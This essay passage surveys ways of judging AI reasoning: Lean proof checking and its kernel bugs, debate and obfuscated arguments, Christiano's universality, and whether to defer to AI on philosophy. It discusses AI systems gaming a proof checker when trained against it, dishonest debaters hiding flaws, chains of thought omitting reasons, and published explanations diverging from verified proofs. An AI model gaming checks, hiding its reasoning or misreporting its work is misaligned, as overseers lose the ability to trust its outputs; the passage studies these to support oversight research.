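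OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini agreed with the experts' verdicts about equally often, but o3-mini's score for reasons was almost 50% lower. In one case, a user had asked for advertisements for a product named Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Both models correctly preferred the second reply. Like the experts, o3 noticed that the first reply broke the limit and never named the product. o3-mini instead praised the second reply for its emoji and for stating that its advertisements were under 100 characters, without checking whether they were. It would presumably also have liked a reply that made the same claim falsely.

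A score of 40% doesn't mean that 60% of a model's reasons are bad, because two people can prefer the same reply for different good reasons, and a model gets no credit for a valid point that the experts left out. The comparison of o3 with o3-mini is more informative, because both were scored against the same lists.

Training can narrow or widen the mismatch. When the researchers rewarded a model only for correct verdicts, its reasons drifted away from the experts'. When they rewarded it only if both its verdict and its reasons matched, the share of points it found rose from 25% to 37%, and its verdicts on two other tests also became more accurate. This is evidence that the experts' reasons were better in general, not just different.

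### Why a list of faults can't give their number

People found each of these faults because they had a way to recognize it. The Go attackers could check the final score. The researchers who tested language models had planted the hint themselves, knew that two answers conflicted, or had experts' reasons to compare against. The list therefore leaves out any unsound belief that none of these methods can detect.

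The length of the list also depends on how hard people have looked. In his comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer wrote that any one attacker probably finds one or two of the many ring faults, more or less by chance, and then keeps exploiting those without finding the others. After one fault is found, we therefore still know little about how many are left.

Comparing independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many faults a system has. Suppose two teams each find 20 faults, and ten of them are the same. The second team found half of the faults that the first team found. If it also found about half of all the faults, there are about 40 in total. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. But the calculation assumes that every fault is equally easy to find. If the system also holds a thousand mistaken beliefs that both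 teams share, neither team will list any of them, and the estimate will still be 40.

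## Methods that check the reasons themselves

People found the faults in KataGo and in language models through evidence outside the system's reasoning, such as a final score. Other methods examine the reasoning directly. They range in strictness from checking every step of a mathematical proof to judging only whether an informed observer would defer to one set of beliefs over another.

### How a proof checker works

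Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. It treats a proof as a program. For example, a proof of "if it is raining, the street is wet" is a function that turns any proof that it's raining into a proof that the street is wet. If someone gives the function a proof that it's cloudy, Lean rejects the step, because the function only accepts proofs that it's raining. A long proof has many such steps, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks each one.

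Lean's kernel accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it or why, so a judge who uses Lean doesn't need to trust the prover. A system that reasoned badly but happened to write a valid proof would get the same result as a brilliant mathematician.

Lean also rejects small gaps that people accept. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026). One well-known proof about algorithms that use random choices needs *nᵏ*/2ⁿ to be less than 1, where *n* is the length of the input. People usually ignore this on paper, because it's true once *n* is large enough. But if *k* is 3, it fails for every *n* from 2 to 9, so a Lean proof has to deal with short inputs separately. Lean would also have rejected Claude 3.7 Sonnet's claim to have ruled out every *n* of 2 or more after examining one case.

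People can now be certain that a proof is correct without anyone having read it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude. According to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, he provided about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any human could check. The next day, the non-profit that develops Lean reported that it had run the code through the checker and had "full confidence" in the proof.

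### Trusting the checker

The judge still has to trust the kernel, which is software and can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two bugs that could have made it accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The release notes from Lean (2026) describe it as a minor addition to the tricks already available to a malicious program running alongside the kernel, and the recommended way of checking suspicious proofs was not vulnerable. Ramana Kumar found the second, which worked even against that method, according to the notes Lean (2026) published six days later.

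The usual protection is to run the proof through several kernels written by different people in different programming languages, since such kernels are unlikely to share a bug. An independent checker called nanoda did not have the second bug. But Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit that bug in Lean and an unrelated one in nanoda.

How much this matters depends on the prover. Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from attempts to mislead. A system with irrational beliefs is very unlikely to stumble on a kernel bug by accident, but if developers reward it whenever the checker accepts its proof, training will favor anything that gets accepted. The program that beat KataGo found a weakness this way, without any intention to deceive. A judge should therefore take the stricter precautions with any system trained against the checker.

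### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even a perfect kernel checks only that a proof establishes its formal statement. Someone still has to check that the statement means what people think it means. For example, Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and a subtraction that would go below 0 gives 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. If income and spending are both natural numbers, Lean will therefore accept a proof that income minus spending is never negative. The theorem is correct for Lean's natural numbers, but it would mislead anyone who applied it to a real budget, where spending can exceed income.

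A result from October 2026 shows what this kind of checking involves. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some way of setting variables to true or false satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition has three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying all the combinations for *n* variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that, for some fixed number *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs about 2ᶜⁿ steps.

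OpenAI announced on October 26 that its AI had refuted the hypothesis, and published a Lean proof. Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterward. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly 2 to the power of

*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*)

The fraction shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, so whatever value of *c* someone picks, the algorithm eventually needs fewer than 2ᶜⁿ steps.

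The Lean proof establishes a weaker bound than the written paper, with the square of log log *n* in the exponent (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). The fraction still shrinks toward zero, so this bound also refutes the hypothesis. The kernel did not check the written paper's faster running time. To accept the refutation from the Lean file alone, a judge would also have to confirm that the file's definitions match the ordinary 3-SAT problem and the ordinary meaning of running time.

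Mathematicians soon removed most of the reason for doubt by writing simpler proofs for human readers. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted theirs within days, and a month later Cook (2026) described a still simpler one in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. A mistake in OpenAI's definitions would not affect these proofs.

People can also misread a correct statement. The refutation concerns what happens as *n* grows without limit, and *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that, for general 3-SAT, algorithms of this type beat the best earlier one only at about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, vastly more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Checking whether a system's statements can all be true together is the same kind of problem as 3-SAT, but the refutation doesn't give judges a fast test for hidden contradictions, because no judge will ever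 have a list of statements long enough to benefit.

### A valid proof beside a faulty explanation

AI companies often publish a Lean proof together with a paper that explains the argument in ordinary mathematical language. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show why Lean's check of the proof does not cover the paper, although readers may assume that it does.

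Researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a faulty proof and asked for a Lean version of that proof. The theorem is that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is −1 or more. The faulty proof factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but when *x* is 0, the expression equals 1 and this product equals −1. The correct factorization is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and neither factor is negative in that range. The model replaced the faulty factorization with the correct one and returned a valid Lean proof. A user who checked only that Lean accepted the result would have thought the original proof was sound.

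This happens because, in the usual procedure, a model keeps revising until Lean accepts the proof. If the written argument contains an error, the model can succeed only by departing from that argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found such departures in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. To bound one quantity, the paper uses four more derivatives than the quantity itself has. The closest Lean theorem uses five more, so it is a weaker result, and it is reached by a different calculation. In another place, both the bound and the method differ. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper's argument is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is right. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

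The paper is the closest thing a judge has to an account of why the system believes the theorem. But the reasons in a paper can be unrelated to the proof that Lean accepted, just as a chain of thought can leave out the hint that led to an answer.

### The hunches behind a proof

A finished proof also contains no record of the guesses that led to it. Anyone searching for a proof has to decide which approaches deserve more time and which unproved steps are probably true. Lean does not test these beliefs. A system could choose its approaches for bad reasons, fail many times, and publish only the attempt that worked.

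The hypothesis itself was a hunch of this kind. Its main support was that people had tried for decades to find a much faster algorithm and had failed. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) says that hundreds if not thousands of results about the difficulty of other problems assumed it. Those results may still be true, as Fortnow notes, but the hypothesis no longer supports them. The paper proposes basing many of them on a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which the new algorithms don't refute. The weaker hypothesis is also unproved, and most of the evidence for it is again that nobody has found a fast enough algorithm.

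The researchers who believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis were wrong but not irrational, since they had good evidence. An AI's hunches might be better or worse founded, and a reader can't tell which from the proofs it publishes. A judge could learn more by asking the system for probabilities on many unsolved problems and scoring those probabilities as the problems are solved, though the score would cover only the problems that someone solves.

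### What a checker that is never wrong must leave unanswered

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* that no system can have all three of these properties, if they are defined strictly. A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". A group of people *trusts* it if they assume that it is accurate. It has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. Under these definitions, a judge cannot have a checker that is as reliable as Lean and can also settle every question people can settle.

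The proof concerns a system A that receives computer programs and judges whether each one is well-behaved, meaning that it eventually stops on every input. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G that takes two inputs: a program P and a record of A's work on P. G does the following:

1. It checks whether the record is a genuine record of A judging P to be well-behaved.
2. If not, it stops.
3. If so, it runs P on the same two inputs and gives a different output from P's.

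Suppose A is accurate. If the record isn't genuine, G stops at once. If the record is genuine, A has judged P to be well-behaved, so P stops, and G stops after P does. G is therefore well-behaved.

Now suppose A judged G well-behaved. Someone could then give G two inputs: G itself and the record of that judgment. The record is genuine, so G would have to run G on those same inputs and give an output different from its own, which is impossible. In practice, G would call itself forever. A's judgment would be false, so an accurate A can never make it. An accurate A can't judge G badly behaved either, since that is also false, so it has to answer "don't know".

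But anyone who assumes that A is accurate can conclude from the argument above that G is well-behaved. A can't safely use the same argument, because announcing the conclusion would make it false. Retraining A to handle G doesn't help, since the same construction then yields a new program that defeats the retrained version.

The definitions are extremely demanding. A system that ever gives one false answer is inaccurate, and one missed problem means it lacks human-level reasoning. Panigrahy and Sharan stress that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and G is a strange program that hardly anyone would need to check. Panigrahy and Sharan also relax one definition by letting the system state probabilities that may be off by up to 25 percentage points. Even then, the system must give no answer about a certain program that provably stops with probability at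 least 99%.

Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human minds can do things machines can't. Philosophers have long argued about whether Gödel's theorem, which this proof resembles, shows that. The people in the proof do better than A only because they assume that A is accurate. If they trust A because of its good track record, and A has one undiscovered fault, their "proof" about G has a false premise. For a judge, Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem is therefore mainly useful as a warning that a checker that gives a verdict on every program must sometimes be wrong. Under mild conditions on the checker, the same holds for judging whether programs ever do something harmful.

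### Debate

Most claims that matter to people have no formal proof. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed testing such claims by having two AI systems, each trained only to win, argue against each other before a human judge. They hoped that defending a lie would be harder than exposing one.

A debate can save the judge work. For example, two systems might disagree about the total of 1,000 invoices. The judge asks each for the totals of the first half and the second half. Because their grand totals differ, the systems must disagree about at least one half, and the judge continues with that one. After ten rounds they disagree about a single invoice, which the judge can read. The judge never has to add up a long list, and a system that lied about the total has to lie about an invoice that the judge can check.

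The first experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two programs had access to the image and argued for different digits by revealing pixels one at a time to a judge, which was a simple image classifier. With six pixels chosen this way, the judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% for six random pixels.

Experiments with language models gave more mixed results. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about a story that the judge had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. But the debaters' advantage was that they had read the story and could quote it to prove points. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a wider range of tasks in the same year. When the debaters were more capable than the judge but had no private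 information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. A judge looking for an irrational belief in a more capable system is usually in this second situation.

Debate also has an advantage when both debaters share a false belief, as copies of one model would. One of them must still argue against the belief, so the judge will hear some case for the truth. That case may be weak if neither debater knows the best evidence.

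### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described a more serious difficulty they had encountered in trials with human debaters. A dishonest debater can make an argument with so many steps that the opponent knows one is wrong but can't find it. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

Suppose, for example, that the dishonest debater says a number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. The debater divides all the possible factors up to the number's square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false. The honest debater can tell that the number isn't prime, because fast tests can show this without finding the factors. But finding the false claim means finding a factor, and for a large enough number nobody knows a fast way to do that. The honest debater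 could show the judge the fast test instead, though in an argument about economics or medicine it may have nothing so convincing.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy called prover–estimator debate. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. A second, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability, but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover can then object that one of the probabilities is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim.

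In the example, the estimator can give each of the 1,000 assertions a probability of 99.9%. If the judge treats them as independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the prover has failed to establish its claim. To recover, it would have to show that a probability is too low. The probability is 0.1 percentage points too low for 999 assertions and 99.9 points too high for the other, but the prover doesn't know which one that is. If it picks an assertion at random, gaining the size of the error when the probability is too low and losing it when the probability is too high, its expected gain is 0.999 × 0.1 − 0.001 × 99.9 = 0, so the prover is now at a disadvantage because it can't locate the flaw.

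As a result, some honest arguments fail as well. If the number really is prime, the estimator can still give each assertion 99.9%, and the honest prover can gain only 0.1 points by objecting. The guarantee that an honest prover can win therefore requires a *stability* assumption, which is that the argument's conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. An argument from 20 separate pieces of evidence, of which any 12 would be enough, is stable, but a chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold is not. Long mathematical proofs are chains of this kind, and Lean handles them well. In other subjects, the method's value depends on how many true claims have stable arguments, which is unknown.

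In any version of debate, the judge assesses the argument a system offers, which may not be the reason the system holds the belief. A system could believe something because of a quirk in its training data and still find a good argument for it in a debate. The judge would then be right to accept the claim, but would not know that the system's other beliefs might come from the same quirk.

### Universality

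Christiano asked in 2019 whether methods such as debate could keep up with every kind of reasoning that works. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he looked for a question-answering system that would be better informed than any computation of roughly its own size or smaller. He called such a system *ascription universal*. He worried that an AI might know something its judges don't, such as a secret weakness in a computer it designed that would let an attacker take control. If the judges' system is universal and the weakness would work, the system will know about it too.

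To define "better informed", Christiano first rejected comparing how accurate two sets of beliefs are on every question, because a better-informed person does worse on some questions. For example, if a healthy patient gets a false positive on a blood test, a doctor who knows the result has a less accurate opinion of that patient than one who doesn't. Christiano also decided against comparing which beliefs are justified, because he had "no idea how to define knowledge or justified belief". He wrote that philosophers had worked on very similar problems for a long time without getting far enough for his purposes.

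He therefore used the judgment of an outside observer. One set of beliefs *epistemically dominates* another, from that observer's point of view, if the observer still trusts the first set after learning anything at all about both. As a formula:

E[*X* | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[*X*] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

Here E is the observer's expectation, E₁ and E₂ are the expectations of the two systems, *X* is any quantity within fixed limits, and Φ is any fact about the two sets of beliefs that is simple enough to state. The left side is what the observer expects *X* to be after learning Φ, and the right side is what the observer expects the first system's estimate of *X* to be.

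Suppose *X* is 1 if there is a recession next year and 0 if there isn't. The observer learns that the first system gives a recession a 30% chance and the second gives it 70%. If the first dominates the second, the observer's own estimate must be 30%. An observer who would move to 45% thinks the second system's estimate reflects something the first missed. The observer's estimate must also be 30% if the news about the second system is vaguer, such as that it is more pessimistic than the first.

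Dominance depends on how the systems reach their beliefs as well as on what they believe. Christiano imagines two computations that give identical answers, one because it calculated the result and the other because someone wrote the result into it. An observer who can see how they work might trust only the first. Katie's belief that her wife is faithful differs in the same way from the same belief held for good reasons, and no accuracy score can detect the difference.

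### Computations that are hard to match

Christiano then considered which computations would be hardest to dominate. His main examples search through many programs, pick one that correctly answers a large set of old questions, and use it on new ones. His candidates for matching them include debate and an imagined organization in which a person passes parts of a question to copies of himself, who can do the same.

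If the chosen program works by **deduction**, the organization has a clear way to match it. The program might start from rules such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying." The organization can check how well these rules explain the old answers. If they explain them well, it can conclude by Bayes' rule that the rules are probably true and make the same deductions.

A program that works by simulation is a harder case. It might model every atom in a room where Alice and Bob are talking, and its results would contain a lot of information about them. The organization could verify that the physics is accurate and still not know which clusters of atoms are Bob. It would have to find a rule that connects atoms to people, and Christiano hopes that finding the rule is not much harder than finding the simulation was.

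Christiano's hardest case is an alien procedure that people know nothing about except that it works. It finds the table of numbers that maximizes one mathematical quantity while satisfying certain constraints, and reports the number in the corner as the chance that the stock market will rise today. If it predicts well, the organization can learn to trust that number. The other numbers might be accurate beliefs about other facts, such as whether two companies will both fail, but they aren't labeled with those facts. A mathematical argument explains why such tables tend to be accurate, but it could be much harder to find than the procedure, and he expects that some good procedures have no clear argument in their favor.

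Christiano suggests that the organization could compare two explanations. The numbers might obey the constraints and the corner might predict well by coincidence, or both might happen because the numbers describe real facts. If the second explanation is simpler overall, a Bayesian would come to trust the rest of the table. Christiano calls this discussion very speculative, and it is the weakest part of the case for universality. The market tests only the corner, so a table whose other entries were slightly wrong might predict the market just as well.

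### Whose beliefs, and by whose judgment

Christiano reads the judges' system's beliefs off its answers, and admits that this would fail if the system answered dishonestly. For the rival computation, he allows any reasonable way of assigning beliefs. If a chess program is trying to win, its moves might show what it thinks about the position, but if it is trying to look human, they might show what it thinks a human would do. In a comment on the post, Stuart Armstrong objected that this amounts to deducing a system's beliefs from its behavior. He had shown with Mindermann that nobody can deduce an irrational agent's preferences from its behavior, even by choosing the simplest account. He expected beliefs to have the same problem, so that the interpreter would be *prescribing* them to the system.

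In reply to a different commenter, Christiano explained that he doesn't assume there is one correct answer about what a system believes. His definition requires the judges' system to be better informed under every reasonable interpretation at once. The judges' system can easily meet this requirement under an interpretation that assigns arbitrary beliefs, since nothing makes those beliefs accurate. This answers much of Armstrong's objection, because nobody needs to pick the right interpretation. But someone still has to decide which interpretations are reasonable, and Christiano says this is the least formal part of his definition.

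Another weakness of the definition is its reliance on an observer. The universal system must know every fact the observer knows, or the observer would sometimes overrule it. And if the observer has a built-in mistake like the one in Yudkowsky's story, a system with the same mistake can pass, while one without it will look badly informed. Christiano hoped that a better definition would not need the observer, probably by tackling justified belief after all.

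### What each method can prove

Proof checkers can expose irrationality that people could not prove in practice. A checker's kernel can find a gap in 17 million lines that no human reader could find. In mathematics, proof checkers also settle what counts as a good reason for everyone who accepts the axioms. Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem shows that any checker that never makes a mistake will leave some questions unanswered.

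Debate also deals with the practical obstacle by narrowing a large disagreement to a point the judge can check. Prover–estimator debate extends this to arguments whose flaws nobody can locate, as long as the honest argument is stable.

Universality is meant for cases where people lack a standard for judging a belief. It replaces the question of whether the belief is justified with whether an observer would defer to it. Because the observer may consider how a system works, universality can also expose some beliefs that no test of the answers could, such as a correct answer that someone wrote into the system by hand.

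None of these methods can prove that there is no undetectable spy in the company. A proof checker would accept the 95% prior as an assumption and check only what follows from it. An opponent in a debate could show that the system's belief depends only on the prior, but the judge would still have to decide whether that prior is unreasonable.

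## When to rely on AI conclusions that nobody can check

No proof checker can verify conclusions in philosophy, ethics and long-range strategy, and usually no later outcome will show whether they are right. For example, an AI system might conclude that people owe as much to those who will live in a thousand years as to their neighbors, and no future event will show whether this is true. People will still have to decide whether to act on such conclusions, and they disagree about what would justify doing so.

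### Whether people can recognize good philosophy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currency, has long warned that powerful AI might act on bad philosophy. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai (2019) contrasted philosophy with mathematics, where a proof settles a dispute, perhaps after a round or two of finding and fixing mistakes. In philosophy, each argument meets a counterargument, and perhaps no fixed number of rounds would settle every question. Dai compared this to a machine that can change its printed answer any number of times. The machine counts as solving a problem if it eventually reaches the right answer and stops changing it, but nobody watching can tell whether the answer will change again.

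Newcomb's problem shows how people can agree on every fact and still disagree about what to do. You can take a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A nearly perfect predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. People who take one box leave with far more money on average. Many philosophers would still take both, because the contents of the closed box are already fixed and taking the open box can only add $1,000. Dai sides with those who take one box, and he sees the popularity of taking both among professional philosophers as a sign that people often can't recognize good philosophy.

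If he is right, people can't reliably train AI to do philosophy, because they will give high ratings to whatever looks convincing. They also can't tell when an AI has become good at it. Dai doubts that AI could simply imitate philosophers. He divides philosophical reasoning into proposing arguments, evaluating them, and changing one's way of thinking in response. A model might learn from philosophers' writing how to evaluate arguments, but it would find few examples of how they came up with new ones, and it couldn't observe how their thinking changed.

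Dai therefore wants people first to understand philosophical reasoning at least as well as they now understand how mathematics and science work. In one forum comment, Dai called the difficulty of philosophy an additional reason to pause or stop AI development. In another, Dai discussed ending a first pause only once people know how to build well-intentioned AIs that are competent at philosophy and strategy. His 2026 interview with Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, covered whether AI systems' wisdom must lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. One reason to expect a lag is that developers can reward correct answers in those subjects.

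In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai (2023) asked why almost nobody else was working on the subject. One commenter replied that people go wrong in long chains of abstract reasoning unless reality regularly corrects them, so they would learn more philosophy by building companies and institutions. Dai asked which philosophical questions anyone had ever cleared up that way. The commenter also suggested that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences, a possibility Dai said he had considered himself. If so, an AI's moral conclusions could differ from ours without being mistaken, and people would have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before delegating anything to AI.

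### Reasons to expect good philosophy from AI

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, makes the case for optimism in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could, at least in principle, build AIs able to find the correct answers to important moral questions. Even if those AIs didn't find the answers, he thinks they would probably come closer than humans do.

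He gives three general reasons. First, philosophy mostly needs no experiments, so AIs could make progress quickly, though he grants that speed doesn't guarantee quality. Second, advanced AIs could do a huge amount of thinking about how to improve AI at philosophy. Third, people already know things they can't verify, such as that the universe is billions of years old and did not appear five minutes ago already looking old. Evolution selected people for reproduction, not for true philosophical beliefs, whereas developers could aim directly at philosophical skill.

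The hypothesis that the universe is five minutes old is the most helpful example for judging hidden irrational beliefs, because no observation counts against it or against the undetectable spy. If people know that the universe is old, then some priors are unreasonable even though no test can expose them, and a judge may be entitled to reject the spy hypothesis on the same grounds. But nearly everyone agrees that the universe is old, so the example doesn't help with questions on which thoughtful people disagree.

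Bentham's Bulldog also thinks that superintelligent systems might become good at philosophy by default, because the general reasoning ability that makes them superintelligent would apply to philosophy too. The main objection, which he raises himself, is that reasoning may only make a system's beliefs more coherent, so a system that starts from the wrong assumptions could stay wrong.

According to *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post from April 2026, the philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks that philosophy is one science among others and advances through the small contributions of thousands of researchers. If he is right, AIs that could do the other sciences should also be able to do philosophy, which would support the optimists. The post also quotes Dai, who argued in 2023 that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that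 the two don't seem to use similar methods. He would therefore be suspicious if the same AI techniques worked equally well for both. The post concludes that Dai is more likely to be right.

Another proposal is that human philosophers would grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agreed with the conclusions. The best AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. This assumes that people can recognize better philosophy than they can produce, which Dai denies. When Adelstein discussed the idea in an interview with Forethought, the host, Fin Moorhouse, was sceptical that repeated self-evaluation would work well enough.

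*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of AI systems that check one another's answers, suggests that checking an answer is easier than producing it only for some tasks. Anyone can check a finished Sudoku without being able to solve it, but checking an answer about an obscure fact takes roughly the same knowledge as giving it. Philosophy probably involves both kinds of check. A grader could spot an argument whose conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, but could spot a false premise only by already knowing that it is false.

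### Extending trust from checkable subjects

Bentham's Bulldog thinks that arguably the most promising plan is one he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or general approaches to reasoning. One might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple theories. The developers would then test the AIs on questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and ask whichever did best the questions whose answers nobody can check.

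The objection is that checkable and uncheckable subjects may need different kinds of reasoning. Suppose two AIs make identical forecasts, but only one believes that the pain of animals matters morally. They would get the same score on every checkable question, so developers couldn't use the contest to choose between them. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the plan might fail this way, since good moral reasoning may require starting with the right intuitions. He replies that a superintelligence would at least lack some common human biases, such as neglecting the size of a problem because it is hard to picture. Developers could also include philosophical questions on which people are confident of the answer, but the contest would then reward AIs for making any mistakes that people share.

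It is hard to test how far trust in an AI can extend. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that nobody can directly measure whether skill carries over to a task that nobody can score. Their team at the UK's AI Security Institute suggests using stand-ins, such as questions that only experts can judge, or research problems solved after a model's training data ended.

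Existing experiments use subjects in which researchers can score answers to both easy and hard questions, and they usually find that skills carry over only partly between the two. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) ranked questions from six datasets by how well thousands of language models had answered them, divided each dataset into ten levels of difficulty, then trained models on one level and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighboring levels, and when the gap was large, it sometimes made models worse. The questions that models found hard were often not the ones that people rated as hard, so the questions that developers choose to start with because they seem easy may not be easy for the model.

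Changing the form of a task can matter more than changing its difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on easier cases usually helped with harder cases in the same form, but training hardly helped and sometimes hurt when the same procedure appeared in a different form.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) report the closest test of whether training on checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones. They trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with different kinds of reinforcement learning, then had another language model compare each version's replies to open-ended requests with those of a reference model. The version without this training won 4.3% of the comparisons. Training on mathematics problems with checkable answers raised this to 29.9%, and training on conversations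 scored by a reward model raised it to 61.2%. Training on 46 times as many checkable questions gave about the same result as the mathematics training, 30.3%.

Training on checkable answers helped elsewhere, but only up to a point. The comparison probably exaggerates the shortfall, because the reward model and the judge both favor replies that people tend to like. The comparison also measures conversation quality, which people can recognize, rather than the truth of moral claims.

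Training for one skill can also change others without anyone noticing. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) used tests of mathematics, safety, ethical judgment and other areas to compare models with versions that had received extra training in reasoning. The results suggest that this training changed the models' behavior in ways that reasoning scores don't reveal. All these experiments used models far weaker than the superintelligent systems in Shulman's plan, whose skills may carry over to more kinds of tasks.

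### Judging research taste by its results

Some judgments that people can't argue for can still be tested by their results. An experienced researcher may feel that one experiment is more promising than another and be unable to explain why, but the results of her choices will show whether the feeling is any good. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used this idea to compare AI models with human experts on eight AI research problems. Each model or expert designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote all the code so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison.

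The test compared how much computing time models and experts needed to reach a given score. If the best expert on a task needed 40 hours and a model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. Nobody had to agree with the model's reasons, so a hunch that worked counted as much as an argument that worked.

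This is good evidence that people can measure how good a judgment is without being able to follow the reasoning behind it, but only where a score exists. Jaffe and Sherburn made their tasks easy to verify, and they gave everyone the research problem, so they didn't test who could choose a good one. When they withheld the scoring method from the models on four of the tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the comparison was unfair to the models because the experts had known how their work would be scored.

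In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested models' judgment by asking which of two proposals for AI safety research was better and comparing the answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. They estimated that another researcher would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and Opus 5 was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

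Opus 5 therefore looks about as good as the experts by one standard and almost useless by the other. The two tests measure different skills, and models may be better at designing experiments than at choosing what to study. But the researchers' opinions may also be a poor standard. Before discussing their disagreements, they agreed with one another only an estimated 53% of the time, and a model with better judgment than theirs would lose points whenever it was right and they were wrong. Without results to compare, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from using a poor standard.

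### Deferring to an expert whose reasons one can't follow

People already rely on experts whose reasons they can't assess. The philosopher John Hardwig defended this in 1985, using the example of a physics paper with 99 authors. No single author could have done all the work, so each had to trust the others. Hardwig concluded that deferring to others is sometimes more rational than thinking for oneself.

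Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a novice could choose between experts who disagree. The novice can compare how they argue, see whether other experts agree, check their credentials, look for biases, and examine their track records. Goldman thought track records might be the best of these. A novice can't assess an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse, but can see whether the eclipse happens when predicted.

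Most of this evidence is weaker for an AI's moral conclusions. No later event tests them the way an eclipse tests an astronomer's prediction, and no institution has a proven way to certify moral experts. An AI may have no money at stake, but training on human approval can bias it toward what people want to hear. Its skill in argument is also poor evidence that it is right. Bowkis and colleagues note that human feedback trains AI to appear correct, so the remaining errors tend to be ones people miss.

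Suppose people find no fault in 95% of an AI's sound moral arguments and in 70% of its unsound ones. If they initially give an argument a 50% chance of being sound, failing to find a fault should raise that chance only to 95/(95 + 70), or about 58%.

Some philosophers also object to deferring on moral questions in particular. Alison Hills argued in 2009 that someone who accepts a trustworthy friend's word that eating meat is wrong may have a true belief but lack moral understanding, because they can't explain why it is wrong or work out what follows in other cases. This matters less to a government, whose first concern is to choose the right policy. But officials who don't understand the reason for a policy may fail to notice when that reason no longer applies.

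### An irreversible policy

Suppose an AI with an excellent forecasting record recommends releasing mice with an inherited genetic change that would spread until no wild mice were left. It argues that most wild mice die in pain within weeks of birth, and that their lives are worse than none because this suffering outweighs anything good in them. Nobody can find a fault in the argument.

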